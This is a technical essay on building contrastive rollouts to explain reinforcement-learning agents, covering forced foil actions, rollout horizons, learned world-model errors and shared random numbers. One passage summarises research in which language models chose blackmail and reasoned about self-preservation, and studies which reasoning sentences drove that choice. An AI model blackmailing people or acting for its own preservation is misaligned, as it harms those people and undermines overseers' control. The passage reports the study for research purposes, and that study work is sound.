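One forced action will usually move an agent less far from familiar states than a takeover does, so these figures probably overstate the danger for a rollout. They still show that a fall in the foil branch may result from the agent's later actions. In some tests, Lan and colleagues also found that agents' own Q values were lower on average in the states from which they went on to fail. A sharp drop in Q just after the forced action could therefore serve as a warning, though it may only mean that the action was a bad one.

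Following the agent's own policy after the alternative action can also hide a mistake. The robot avoids the resurfaced ramp and takes the corridor, which returns 14, although crossing the ramp without turning back would return about 16.4. When the simulator forces the robot onto the ramp, it still turns back because it is using its old action values, and the trip returns 12. A watcher comparing 14 with 12 concludes that the robot chose well, when crossing would have gained it about 2.4 points.

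This limits what the method in *Know your Trajectory* (Clifford, Jay and colleagues, 2025) can show. At each state in a recorded run, the method forces an action different from the agent's, then lets the policy continue. The paper tests this on a simulated swinging mechanical arm and a simulated lunar lander, using runs from throughout training. Every foil did worse than the original for runs picked by the paper's own importance measure, but some did better for runs picked by the usual Q gap, so forcing one action at a time can expose a weak run. However, the paper also takes the absence of a better foil as evidence that the agent's path is "robustly superior to alternatives". The robot would pass the same test after the resurfacing, even though it would wrongly turn back if it were one step up the ramp. Its normal route never goes there, so the test would never force it to do anything else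 at that point.

### Forcing a sequence or a whole plan

The builder has to force more than one action to show the crossing. Amitai and colleagues suggest this as future work because a single deviation is often negligible or easy to reverse, especially when actions are continuous.

*TalkToAgent* holds the alternative action for several time steps before the agent takes over again. In its tests, an agent controls the water levels in four connected tanks by setting the voltages of two pumps. When a user asks what would happen if one pump ran at 2.5 volts, the system holds that voltage for 200 seconds (ten time steps). It can also run a foil that the user has described in words, or a simple on-off controller, for the same period.

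A longer foil can reveal a trade-off that a brief one might not. In one case, the water level in a tank at first moved away from its target, and the user asked what would have happened if the agent had done the opposite. That reduced the problem in that tank but worsened it in another, and made overall control worse.

The builder can decide how many actions to force by adding them one at a time until the agent carries on with the plan by itself. For example, if the simulator forces the robot to take two steps up the ramp and it doesn't fall, the robot is one step from the customer and will choose the third step itself. Two forced actions are therefore enough to show the crossing.

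In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) count interventions in a similar way for language models that write out their reasoning before they act. They removed a sentence from the reasoning and let the model continue. The same idea often came back later, so they kept intervening until it stopped coming back. In scenarios where the models chose to blackmail someone, sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them hardly changed the decision. Sentences that set out a plan were harder to remove and affected the decision more. When the researchers removed each sentence only once, all kinds of sentences seemed about equally important. Similarly, an action that an agent immediately undoes can seem unimportant only because the builder stopped intervening too soon.

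There is little evidence on which continuation rule makes the better explanation. Wehner and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. One of their methods forces three deviations and then follows the agent's policy. The other searches for a whole sequence of actions that scores well on qualities such as a large difference in reward. A neural network trained on the searched sequences predicted rewards significantly better than one trained on the deviations, although each searched example took about 15 seconds to generate, compared with 5 for the deviation method. The network was a substitute for a human, and the aim was to explain a reward function, so the result may not apply to people who want to understand a decision.

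### What the question leaves out

People often name one action when they mean a plan. In an example from Borgo and colleagues, two trucks at a depot each take one package to a different place. The user wants to keep a truck in reserve, and asks why the first package doesn't go into the truck that already holds the second. If the planner starts from scratch and only has to include that loading action at some point, it swaps the packages and still uses both trucks. If it keeps the original plan up to that point, loads the first package as the user suggested, and replans from there, one truck makes both deliveries and the other stays in reserve.

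But keeping the earlier steps can make the foil look worse than it is. In another version of the example, the second driver has to walk a long way to the depot. The new plan doesn't need that driver but still includes the walk, and takes 186 time units. When the planner also reworks the steps before the loading, the deliveries take 104.

*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) likewise keeps the original plan up to the user's action and replans what follows. A contrastive rollout does much the same, because it starts from the state where the agent made its decision. By then the agent may already have prepared for the action it preferred. If the robot had driven past a shorter way onto the ramp because it meant to take the corridor, a rollout from the junction would make the ramp look worse than it would have been for a robot that had planned to use it. The builder could mention this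 or start both branches earlier.

### A foil policy that fades

Van der Waa and colleagues take a different approach in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences*. They change the agent's action values so that it favours the user's suggestion near the starting state and goes back to its usual behaviour further away. The foil policy uses the sum of two action values:

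Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Q_t is what the agent learned in training. Q_I represents the user's question, and comes from simulations in which the agent earns a bonus for doing what the user suggested. The suggestion can be a rule with several parts, such as "move right until you hit a wall, then move up". The bonus shrinks with a Gaussian weight:

w = exp(−(d / σ)²)

Here d is the distance between the simulated state and the starting state. The weight is 1 at the start, 0.37 at a distance of σ and almost zero at 3σ. The builder has four settings to choose:

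- σ sets how far from the starting state the user's suggestion still has an effect.
- n is the number of steps to simulate. It should be at least 3σ, so that the agent's own policy has time to take over again.
- ε sets how strongly the foil policy favours the suggested action over the agent's usual one.
- λ_f is the discount factor for Q_I. At 0, the agent takes the suggested action whenever it is close enough to the start. Near 1, it may do something else first if that gives it more chances to take the suggested action later.

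Van der Waa and colleagues prefer this to forcing the user's actions because the agent can still depart from the suggestion when another action would yield more reward. The simulation therefore stays closer to how the agent would really behave.

Anyone who implements the method should check the formula for the bonus. As printed, it multiplies the weight by (1 + ε) and by the immediate reward of the suggested action minus that of the agent's usual action. If the suggested action has the lower reward, the "bonus" is negative and discourages the action it should encourage. At the junction it would be zero, because every action costs 1 point. The formula also includes the factor λ_f/λ, where λ is the agent's own discount factor, and this removes the bonus entirely when λ_f is 0. To have the effect that the paper describes, the bonus has to make up for the difference in action values. With λ_f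 at 0, a version that does this is:

Q_I = w × (Q_t of the usual action − Q_t of the suggested action) × (1 + ε)

Suppose the suggestion is "go up the ramp", ε is 0.5 and distance is the number of steps from the junction. At the junction, the usual action is worth 14 and the ramp 12, so the bonus is 2 × 1.5 = 3. That raises the ramp's value to 15, and the robot steps onto it. There, going back is worth 13 and carrying on is worth 12.1. If σ is 2, the weight is 0.78 and the bonus is about 1.05. This raises the value of carrying on to 13.15, so the robot crosses. If σ is 1, the weight is 0.37 and the bonus is about 0.5, so the robot turns back.

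At the junction, however, its distance from the start is zero again and the full bonus applies, so it steps back onto the ramp and keeps stepping on and off until the simulation ends. If the suggestion were to wait, the robot would never leave the junction. Both problems are solved by replacing the distance in the weight with the number of steps since the decision. With σ at 1, the robot then turns back once and takes the corridor. But whether the watcher sees a crossing still depends on σ, which few watchers would know to ask about.

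Builders can also start from an outcome instead of an action. Rachum and colleagues describe a method that takes a target return and searches for a policy that achieves it while staying as close as possible to the agent's own. Several policies may be equally close, and the method can find different ones depending on where its search begins. The foil may also be another agent's entire policy, as in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), which runs two agents for a fixed number of steps from each state where they disagree. This helps someone choose between the agents, but it doesn't isolate the effect of one action, because the second agent may behave differently at every step.

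People may prefer explanations that cover more than one action. In a pilot survey by van der Waa and colleagues, 82 people compared example explanations of an agent crossing a small grid and tended to prefer those about its strategy to those about its next action. The researchers caution that explanations of the next action may have seemed trivial because the best one was usually obvious in such a simple grid. The survey didn't test whether people understood the agent better.

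### Plans the agent would never follow

A forced plan can mislead viewers about what the agent will do. Someone who watches the committed crossing learns that the ramp is dangerous, but may also expect a robot that strays onto it to keep going. A site manager might then put up a barrier to prevent falls that would never happen, since the robot would turn back before the dangerous part. To predict what the robot would do on the ramp, the manager needs the rollout that forces only one action.

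A fixed list of actions can also be unfair to the alternative, because the robot can't react to what happens along the way. If a person steps onto the ramp during the simulation, the robot will drive into them, which nobody who suggests using the ramp intends. A plan with conditions, such as "cross, but stop if someone is in the way", would be a fairer foil.

One precaution is to consider only foils that the agent might choose itself. Wehner and colleagues' search method discards any action that the policy would take no more than 0.3% of the time. Macar and colleagues' results give a good reason for a similar restriction in language models. When they inserted handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail, the models often ignored or quickly overrode them, and the effect was small. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had generated at that point in its reasoning had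 much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

This restriction would rule out the question about the robot, though, because the robot's policy always takes the corridor, so every foil has a probability of zero. The watcher wants to know about the ramp because the robot doesn't use it. The builder can show the committed crossing and explain that the simulator forced it and that the robot would otherwise have turned back after one step.

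## Choosing how many steps to simulate

The corridor takes six steps and the committed crossing takes three, so the builder has to decide how long to keep both simulations running. That decision alone can reverse the answer. If both branches stop after the same number of steps, the robot has collected these points on average:

| Steps simulated | Corridor | Committed crossing | Corridor minus crossing |
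|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | −6 | +4 |
| 3 | −3 | 11.1 | −14.1 |
| 4 | −4 | 11.1 | −15.1 |
| 5 | −5 | 11.1 | −16.1 |
| 6 or more | 14 | 11.1 | +2.9 |

After two steps the corridor looks a little better than the ramp, after three it looks far worse, and the comparison matches the full returns only from the sixth step on. Every figure in the table is correct, but the ranking changes because the ramp's one danger comes at step 2 and its 20 points at step 3, while the corridor's 20 points don't arrive until step 6. A builder who stops the rollouts after step 3, 4 or 5 therefore counts the ramp's delivery but not the corridor's.

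Stopping too early can also make the agent's choice look better than it is. If the simulator forces only the first step onto the ramp, the robot turns back and delivers the parcel after eight steps. After seven, it has −7 points and is one step from the customer, while the robot that took the corridor has finished with 14. The gap is 21 points at that stage and falls to 2 one step later.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, show a similar pattern in the Atari game *Seaquest*. They compared the rewards an agent expected from firing at once with those it expected from doing nothing for a step. The agent expected a reward slightly sooner if it fired than if it did nothing, and the same rewards after that. A rollout that stopped between those two times would make firing look clearly better, even though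 its only advantage is a slightly earlier reward.

### Adding the value of what is left

A builder who has to stop early can add the agent's own estimate of the rest, which is the state value V of the last simulated state:

total = discounted rewards over H steps + γᴴ × V(last state)

After four steps in the corridor, the robot has −4 points and two steps left, so V is 18 and the total is 14. The crossing has ended by then, with an average total of 11.1. The difference is 2.9, which is correct, and it is the same at every horizon of two or more steps.

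A one-step rollout ends at the bottom of the ramp, where the agent's V is 13 because the agent would turn back. The ramp's total is therefore 12, and the difference is 2. That difference is correct for a robot that turns back, but not for one that commits to crossing. V reflects the agent's own policy, so the builder should add it only after the simulator has finished forcing actions.

The builder also has to distinguish a run that has ended from a simulation that stopped before the run ended. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, call these termination and truncation. After a fall or a delivery, the robot can earn nothing more, so the builder must add zero for future reward. The agent's network could give a meaningless value for a fallen robot, since the agent never had to act from that state.

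Adding V corrects the total but doesn't change what the watcher sees. A watcher who sees four steps will usually see one robot at the customer's door and the other still in the corridor, and will then read that the corridor is worth more. The difference is due to 18 points that aren't shown on the screen, so the watcher has to trust the same agent whose judgment is in question.

On the resurfaced ramp, where falls have become rare, one forced step plus the agent's old V still gives only 12. Forcing a second step before adding V replaces an outdated estimate with a simulated outcome, which raises the total to 16.4 and reveals the agent's mistake.

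Ni and colleagues found the same trade-off when training agents on recorded data. Values learned this way tend to be too high, particularly for actions that the data don't cover. Longer rollouts reduced this overestimation because more of the total came from simulated rewards and the value estimate at the end was discounted more heavily. Their agents routinely trained on rollouts of 64 to 512 steps, and versions limited to short rollouts failed because they severely overestimated values. But longer rollouts also make the total depend more on the simulator, which may have its own errors.

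### Splitting a value by time step

A builder can show what the agent expects at each step, since a single number hides the timing. The corridor's list is −1 five times and then +19, and the committed crossing's is −1, −5 and +17.1. The two lists show why the comparison changes at steps 3 and 6.

Towers and colleagues built this into the agent's network. For each action, their network outputs N + 1 numbers instead of the usual single value. The first N are the expected rewards at each of the next N steps, the last covers everything after that, and they add up to the usual action value. To train the network, they take its numbers for the next state, discount them and move each one place later. The reward the agent has just received goes in first place, and the last two numbers are added together to keep the total at N + 1. Retrained Atari agents scored about as well as the originals, although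 training ran about 10% slower.

That last number shows V at the cut-off. If it is most of the total, the viewer knows that most of the agent's reason comes from what it expects after the listed steps.

In their example, a drone can fly up to a treasure worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. It reaches the treasure at the fifth step and the first coin at the second. With a discount factor of 0.95, going up is worth 3.26 and going down 3.52. Someone who counted the points in a video would find 4 on each route and not see why the drone preferred the coins. The difference comes entirely from discounting, so a rollout of a discounting agent should show either discounted rewards or when each reward arrives.

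Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, train a separate explainer without changing the agent. The explainer learns the expected return over one step, two steps, three steps and so on, and subtracting each from the next gives the contribution of a single step. It can also estimate the probability of an event at a given step, such as a taxi picking up its passenger at step 4 or running out of fuel at step 10. It learns these values for actions the agent avoids as well as those it takes, so a user can compare a fact and a foil without simulating either.

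In one example, they compare a taxi going south, which its policy prefers, with the same taxi going east. Going south most likely leads to a pickup at step 2 and a drop-off at step 7, but with a roughly 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6. Going east leads to the fuel station first. The difference in expected return varies along the way and decisively favours south by step 29. A viewer who saw only the first six steps would see the danger of going south without most of the benefit.

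Both methods need extra training, and both give averages, so no robot on the ramp ever receives 17.1 points at step 3. *TalkToAgent* instead gets its breakdown by time from simulating only the most probable trajectory. This requires a simulator but no change to the agent.

### Rules for stopping

A builder who wants to show a rollout still has to end it somewhere. For the committed crossing, the common rules give these results:

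| Stopping rule | Where it stops | Corridor minus crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number, such as seven | Step 7 | +2.9 on average |
| Length set by the discount factor | Never, as the robot doesn't discount | No result |
| End of the episode | Step 6, when both runs are over | +2.9 on average |
| First event in only one branch | Step 2 after a fall, otherwise step 3 | +40 after a fall, otherwise −20 |
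| Reconvergence | At the customer, or never after a fall | −3 when the crossing succeeds |

The simplest choice is a fixed number of steps. Amitai and colleagues use seven in COViz, a number they say they based on their highway simulator. With too few steps, the consequences of the alternative action don't have time to appear. As more steps are added, the states after the decision increasingly influence what the viewer sees, so the video becomes less about the decision itself. These reasons explain why a horizon can be too short or too long, but not how to find a good one for another environment.

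The right number of steps can differ between two nearly identical states. With 10 units of fuel, Ruggeri and colleagues' taxi usually drops off its passenger around step 10. With 9 units, it refuels first and drops off the passenger between steps 23 and 29. A 15-step rollout from the first state would show the drop-off, but one from the second would end too early and make it look as if the taxi never delivers its passenger.

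For a discounting agent, the builder can calculate how much discounted reward a rollout could leave out. If no reward is larger than 1 in size, Ruggeri and colleagues' bound on everything after H steps is γᴴ/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, keeping that below 1 takes 459 steps. The error in a comparison can be twice as large, because one branch may be missing good outcomes and the other bad ones. A popular rule of thumb, 1/(1 − γ), gives only 100 steps here and leaves out 37% of the total discount weight. The discount factor sets an outer limit on how far ahead outcomes could have mattered to the agent, but most decisions play out much sooner, and a 459-step video of a robot is longer than people want to watch.

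Running to the end of the episode avoids truncation, and it is the best choice for a short task like the delivery. It is less useful when the task has no natural end. The cars in Amitai and colleagues' highway simulator have no destination, and each run stops after 80 steps unless there is a crash first. By then, later decisions and chance events have usually affected the run more than the action in question has.

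At the junction, stopping at the first event that happens in only one branch gives the worst results of all, even though that event is often what the viewer wants to know about. Nine times in ten, the rollout ends when the robot on the ramp delivers its parcel, while the other robot is still halfway along the corridor. The builder can fix this by treating that event as the earliest point to stop and continuing until the robot in each branch has either delivered its parcel or failed.

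The reconvergence rule works best when the foil rejoins the fact's path, as when the robot steps onto the ramp and turns back. The builder can then stop at the junction and report the 2 lost points without simulating the corridor. An agent that discounts future rewards also loses a little on each later reward, because it arrives two steps late. The rule needs a backup for branches that never meet, and it can't be applied run by run when some runs end in failure. The −3 in the table covers only the successful crossings, so averaging those alone would leave the falls out of the comparison.

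### How errors build up in a learned simulator

With an exact simulator, a longer rollout costs only time. A learned world model makes a small mistake at each step and then uses the result as the starting point for the next, so later steps are less reliable. A simple bound shows how much less. It rests on two assumptions:

- Starting from a true state, the model's prediction of the next state is off by at most e, in whatever units measure the distance between states.
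- Starting from two states a distance d apart and taking the same action, the model predicts next states that are at most L × d apart. L is the growth factor.

After one step, the error is at most e. At the next step the model starts from a state that is already off by e. It can stretch that error to Le, and it adds a new mistake of up to e. In general:

error after k + 1 steps ≤ L × (error after k steps) + e

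Applying this H times from an error of zero gives a sum with a standard closed form:

error after H steps ≤ e(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹) = e(Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1)

*Predictive but Not Plannable* (Li, Li et al., 2026) derives a bound of this form for world models that predict a compressed version of what a camera sees. With L at 1.1, the bound is about 9.5e after 7 steps and 164e after 30. The formula doesn't apply when L is exactly 1, but the sum is then He, or 30e after 30 steps. With L at 0.9, the error never exceeds 10e, because earlier errors shrink at each step.

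Whether L is above or below 1 depends largely on the task. A robot balancing on two legs turns a small tilt into a large one, while a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl ends up in the same place wherever it started. The actual error can be smaller than the bound, since mistakes in different directions can cancel out. It can also be larger, because the bound assumes that the model and the real environment receive the same actions. In a rollout the policy picks actions from the predicted states, so a small error near a junction can send the robot down the wrong corridor.

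Errors in the return can grow faster than errors in the state, because every step adds another reward computed from a slightly wrong state. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) shows that the return error caused by next-state prediction can grow with the square of the horizon, while the return error caused by the reward model grows only in proportion to the horizon. Going from 7 steps to 30 would multiply the error from next-state prediction by about 18 and the error from the reward model by about 4.

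### Rollouts that look right and end wrong

Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WorldOracle*, measured these errors against real robots. They recorded attempts to pick fruit, hang towels, pour water and pull drawers, and gave learned simulators the same first image and the same actions. They then compared the predicted video with the real one. The overall score, out of 100, averages three things: whether the physical outcome was right, whether the robot and the objects were in the right places, and whether the area around them looked right. Scores for the first 30 seconds were much better than scores for complete episodes of about two minutes:

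| Simulator | First 30 seconds | Whole episode |
|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| Cosmos 3 | 54.0 | 26.6 |
| DreamDojo | 50.6 | 27.1 |

The kind of error matters as much as the amount. In one example, the real gripper misses a piece of fruit but the simulated gripper picks it up. Over whole episodes, GE-Sim 2.0 scored 97 for keeping the robot's arms in the right place across three camera views but only 60 for getting the physical outcome right. A viewer would see the robot move correctly and convincingly, then succeed at a task it had actually failed.

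Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models* that realistic images can hide physical errors in this way. *WorldPhy* (2026) tested 13 video world models on robot tasks and found persistent weaknesses in how they handled contact and support between objects, which determine whether a wheel grips a ramp.

*Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (Schäfer, Moller and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether a world model's rollouts reflect changes in friction. The researchers used DreamerV3, an agent that learns by practising inside its own world model, to control a simulated two-legged walker. As they lowered the ground's friction from 0.5 to 0.1, the walker's score in the exact physics simulator fell from about 650 to 200. They also measured how far each movement departed from carrying on at the same speed. This measure changed with friction in the exact simulator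 but stayed flat in the model's rollouts, so the imagined walker moved in much the same way on ground where the gait had collapsed in the exact simulator.

The effect in exact physics appeared over 64 steps but not over 16, because slipping takes several footfalls to build up. A builder who tested the world model only on short rollouts would have missed the problem. The measure was about 180 times as high in the model as in exact physics over 16 steps, but only about 30 times as high over 64. Schäfer and colleagues attributed the drop partly to the imagined motion dying away, which lowered the average. An error averaged over the whole rollout can therefore fall as the rollout gets longer, even if the prediction is no better.

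The experiments covered only one kind of walker and one family of models. The model also received only five frames, less than a full stride, before it began predicting, so it may not have had enough information to detect that the ground was slippery.

A model that predicts accurately over a few steps may still do badly over many. *SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia et al., 2025) compared four types of model on simple physical systems such as spinning and rolling objects. The error of one of them, MoSim, started relatively low but grew exponentially as the rollouts got longer. The other three were less sensitive to length. On the spinning task, error fell over time because the object came to rest and became easy to predict.

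### Why the foil branch may be less accurate

A world model usually learns from records of the agent's behaviour, which contain few examples of actions the agent avoids. The delivery robot may have driven along the corridor thousands of times and crossed the ramp only 20 times, early in training. If each crossing has a 10% chance of a fall, the probability of no falls in 20 crossings is 12%, and the probability of at most one is 39%. A simulator that learned a fall rate of 5% (one fall in 20) or less would predict a return of at least 14.05 for the ramp and rank it above the corridor.

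Ni and colleagues use a choice between two slot machines to demonstrate the problem. They trained a group of models on data from only one machine, then measured how much the models disagreed about each. The disagreement was about ten times as large for the unplayed machine.

Ruggeri and colleagues' explainer was also less dependable for actions the taxi's policy didn't choose, even though they trained it on exploratory data that covered such actions. Its largest error in the probability of a drop-off was 0.12 for chosen actions and 0.44 for the others. For the probability of a move, the largest errors were 0.28 and 0.78. Average errors were similar for both groups, and for refuelling the largest error was slightly smaller for the actions not chosen. Most foils would therefore be about as accurate as the facts, but an occasional one would be badly wrong, and someone who saw only one comparison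 couldn't tell whether its foil was accurate.

The errors may also be biased toward success. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) altered robot actions so that they should fail, for example by weakening the grip or releasing an object too early. They call a simulator's tendency to show success anyway "optimism bias", and attribute it to training data that consist mostly of successful runs. The smaller version of DreamDojo showed the failure 48.7% of the time. After further training on mostly successful runs, it completed normal tasks 92% of the time, up from 14%, but showed failures only 23.1% of the time. A model seven times larger showed failures 12.8% of the time, with or without the extra training.

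In a contrastive rollout, this bias would tend to make a risky foil look too good. The simulated robot would take the ramp and reach the customer without trouble, and the watcher would conclude that the agent was wrong to choose the corridor. Other errors could favour the agent. For example, an unfamiliar state might make the simulated robot behave erratically after a foil action that is harmless in reality.

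Searching for a good foil makes the first problem worse. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes how a planner that optimizes against an imperfect model can exploit the model's errors and favour plans that would never succeed. Suppose a builder tries to reveal the agent's mistakes by simulating every alternative and showing the one with the highest return. That alternative may rank highest only because the simulator got it wrong. The more alternatives the builder simulates, the more likely it is that at least one looks good by mistake.

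A larger error at the start also carries through the rest of the branch. Suppose the model's first error after the foil is 10e, and each later error is e because the robot has returned to familiar states. With L at 1.1, the bound after seven steps is about 25e in the foil branch and 9.5e in the fact branch.

Ni and colleagues limit the damage by ending a rollout when the models in the group disagree too much. If a builder applies this rule to each branch separately, the ramp rollout may stop after one step while the corridor rollout runs to the end, which again compares a finished journey with an unfinished one. Both branches should stop at the earlier point. Adding V to the shorter branch instead is risky, because an agent's value estimates are also likely to be least accurate in states it seldom visits.

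### Finding a horizon for a particular comparison

A builder can look for a suitable horizon directly:

1. Run many pairs of rollouts to the end of the episode, or as far as is practical. Record the average difference in return after each step, with and without V.
2. Mark every point where the ranking changes. For the committed crossing, the corridor moves ahead at step 2, falls behind at step 3 and moves ahead for good at step 6.
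3. Take recorded runs that the simulator didn't learn from, replay their actions in it, and find the step at which its predictions stop being good enough. Do this separately for runs that begin with the fact and runs that begin with the foil. The lower of the two limits is the cap.
4. Choose the shortest horizon that comes after the last change in ranking, provided that it is below the cap.

A simulator should count as "good enough" if it is accurate about whatever decides the comparison. The ramp becomes better than the corridor if the ramp's fall rate drops below about 5.1%, so the builder needs to know whether the simulator produces roughly the right number of falls, which a close match between images doesn't show. The recorded runs should include failures, and the builder should look at the error at each step instead of an average over the run.

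The cap on steps applies only to the simulator and tasks it was found for. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) replays the same 100-step stretches of robot activity through three world models. The models' images are about equally good early on, but from step 50 one model's images differ substantially from the real recording in several cases. A builder who switched to that model from one of the others would have to find the cap again.

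Sometimes the cap comes before the last change in ranking, so steps the simulator can't predict well still affect which action is better. If the robot's simulator were reliable for only four steps, the builder could show those four steps and label the remaining 18 points in the corridor as the agent's own estimate. The builder should also state in the caption that without this estimate the ramp would be 15.1 points ahead. If the simulator can't be trusted even for the first step onto the ramp, the builder needs some test crossings before showing the comparison.

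## Using the same random events in both branches

So far, chance has affected only the ramp. Suppose that both routes now end at the customer's front door, which is open on half of all trips. When it is shut, the robot loses 4 steps before someone opens it. Taking the corridor immediately returns 14 if the door is open and 10 if it is shut. Waiting a step first returns 13 or 9, which is 1 point less in either case.

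A simulator that decides the door's position separately for each branch produces four equally likely pairs:

| Door in the corridor branch | Door in the waiting branch | Corridor minus waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | +1 |
| Open | Shut | +5 |
| Shut | Open | −3 |
| Shut | Shut | +1 |

The average difference is 1, which is correct, but waiting comes out ahead by 3 points in one pair in four. If the door is in the same state in both branches, the corridor comes out ahead by 1 in every pair. Using the same random draws for the same events in both branches is an old simulation technique called common random numbers.

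### Two questions about chance

Suppose the robot took the corridor, found the door shut and finished with 10 points. If the site manager asks whether robots generally do better by waiting a step, we need an interventional comparison, which samples the random events again and compares the average of 12 points for the corridor with 11 for waiting. If the manager asks whether waiting would have helped on this trip, we need a counterfactual comparison, which keeps the door shut and compares 10 points with 9. A fresh simulation would give the waiting robot an open door half the time, and the manager might wrongly conclude that waiting would have earned 3 more points.

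Someone who asks "Why did the robot take the corridor?" usually wants the first kind, because the robot didn't know about the door when it chose. Judging the choice by what happened on this trip can make it look better or worse than it was. A robot that crosses the ramp without falling gets 3 points more than it would have got by taking the corridor on the same trip, but the ramp is still the worse choice on average. The second kind suits an inquiry into a particular late delivery or accident.

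Shared draws are useful in both interventional and counterfactual comparisons. In an interventional comparison, the simulator generates new sets of draws, uses each set in both branches, and averages the results. A counterfactual comparison reuses the draws from the run that happened, so the builder first has to find out what they were.

### A fixed function plus noise

To keep the luck and change the action, the builder has to separate the two. A structural causal model, a framework developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, does this by writing each step as a fixed function with a random input:

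next state = f(state, action, noise)

Once the noise is known, the next state is no longer random. For the ramp, the noise could be a number U drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the robot falls if U is below 0.1. Suppose the robot could also creep over the dangerous stretch, which halves the chance of a fall. When it creeps, it falls only if U is below 0.05.

If the robot fell at normal speed, would creeping have saved it? The calculation has three steps:

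1. Infer the noise. The robot fell, so U was somewhere between 0 and 0.1.
2. Change the action. Creeping lowers the threshold to 0.05.
3. Simulate again with the inferred noise. Half of the possible values of U are below 0.05, so the robot would still have fallen with a probability of 50%.

A fresh simulation of creeping gives 5%. The answers differ because the fall is evidence that this was a bad moment to be on the ramp. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) sorts such events into groups according to the noise. Here, a value below 0.05 means a fall at either speed, a value between 0.05 and 0.1 means a fall that creeping would prevent, and anything higher means no fall. Nobody can tell which of the first two groups a real fall belongs to, because the robot crossed at only one speed.

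### How much noise the shared draws remove

The variance of a difference between two returns shows when sharing helps:

Var(G_fact − G_foil) = Var(G_fact) + Var(G_foil) − 2 Cov(G_fact, G_foil)

Averaging the difference over M independent pairs divides its variance by M. The door gives each branch a variance of 4. If each branch draws the door separately, the covariance is zero, so the difference between the corridor and waiting has a variance of 8, and it takes 800 pairs to bring the standard error of the average down to 0.1. If both branches share the same draw, the covariance is 4, so the variance of the difference is zero and one pair is enough.

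Against the committed crossing, sharing the door reduces the variance only from about 300 to 293, because nearly all of it comes from the fall, which has no counterpart in the corridor. Nine in ten pairs that share the door still show the ramp ahead by 3 points. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) distinguish luck that affects every action alike, such as the door, from luck that changes the effect of an action, such as the fall. In their method for training agents, with groups of four rollouts, shared noise is guaranteed to reduce the variance if the spread from the first kind is at least 3.8 times the spread from the second.

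Sharing random numbers can also increase the variance of the difference between branches. If a badly written simulator used one random number so that the door was shut in one branch whenever it was open in the other, the covariance would be −4 and the variance would double to 16.

*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) shows how large the benefit can be. It introduces FLARE, a simulator in which eight agents fight a fire that spreads at random. FLARE can save any moment, including the state of its random number generator, and replay it with different actions. One test replayed a single step with and without one agent's firefighting, to measure how much burning it prevented. The variance of this measure was 934 times as large when the two replays used separate random draws as when they shared them. Firefighting can't make the fire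 worse under the simulator's rules, but it appeared to in 46.9% of the samples with separate draws and in none with shared draws.

Sharing random draws did not reduce the noise enough when the replays ran to the end of the episode. For one agent network, even 256 replays of each action with shared draws were too noisy to rank an agent's 20 actions. After one step, the two branches differ only where the agent treated the ground. By the end, the fire has spread differently and all eight agents have reacted to it, so the shared draws cancel less of the noise. This is another reason to prefer a short horizon when the decision allows it.

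Subtracting one learned action value from another avoids simulation noise but may give a less accurate estimate of the difference between the actions. Moghaddasi also examined four networks trained to estimate the team's return for each action. The networks explained 91% to 95% of the variance in returns, but their estimates of individual actions' credit were 9 to 42 times as large as the credit measured in the replays. A network can predict the return accurately and still badly misestimate the difference between two actions, because random events affect the team's return far more than one agent's action does.

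### Why the same seed is not enough

Programs get their random numbers from a generator that produces a fixed sequence from a starting value, called the seed. Starting both branches with the same seed gives them the same random events, but only as long as both use the numbers in the same order.

Suppose the robot's simulator uses one random number at every step to decide whether a pedestrian appears in the background, and one for the door. The corridor robot reaches the door after six steps, so its door gets the seventh number. The robot that waited has used one more number by the time it reaches the door, so its door gets the eighth. The outcomes at the two doors are now unrelated, and one pair in four again shows waiting ahead by 3 points, although the builder set the same seed and believes the branches match.

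Epidemiologists often meet this problem when they compare simulated populations with and without a treatment. Buffalo and colleagues give the example of a placebo vaccine. It protects nobody, but the program still draws a random number for each recipient to check whether it did. Every later infection, recovery and meeting then gets a different number than in the run without the vaccine, so the placebo appears to change the course of the epidemic. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, point out that for this reason even a purely beneficial treatment can seem to increase disease.

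A builder can run the same kind of test on a robot simulator by adding a dummy action that only uses up a random number, then comparing the run with the original. If anything later in the run changes, the branches don't share their draws properly. A pass is weaker evidence, because another action might disturb the order of the draws in a way that this one doesn't.

### Giving every event its own number

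The repair is to look up each random number by the name of the event instead of taking the next one in the sequence:

U(event) = g(seed, event name)

The function g turns the seed and an event's name into a number that behaves like a random draw but is always the same for the same inputs. With the same seed, "customer's door" gets the same number in both branches, no matter how many pedestrians appeared on the way. A fall check that happens only on the ramp has its own name, which the corridor branch never uses. A new seed gives every event a new number, which produces a new trip.

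Buffalo and colleagues call this event-keyed random number generation. It needs a generator that can produce any number on request. Of two common designs, one takes roughly twice as long as a standard generator and the other is about 5% faster, not counting the time to work out the names. Klein and colleagues reach a similar result by giving each type of decision its own sequence and each simulated person a fixed place in it. In some of their applications, this cut the number of simulations needed for a given precision by more than a factor of ten.

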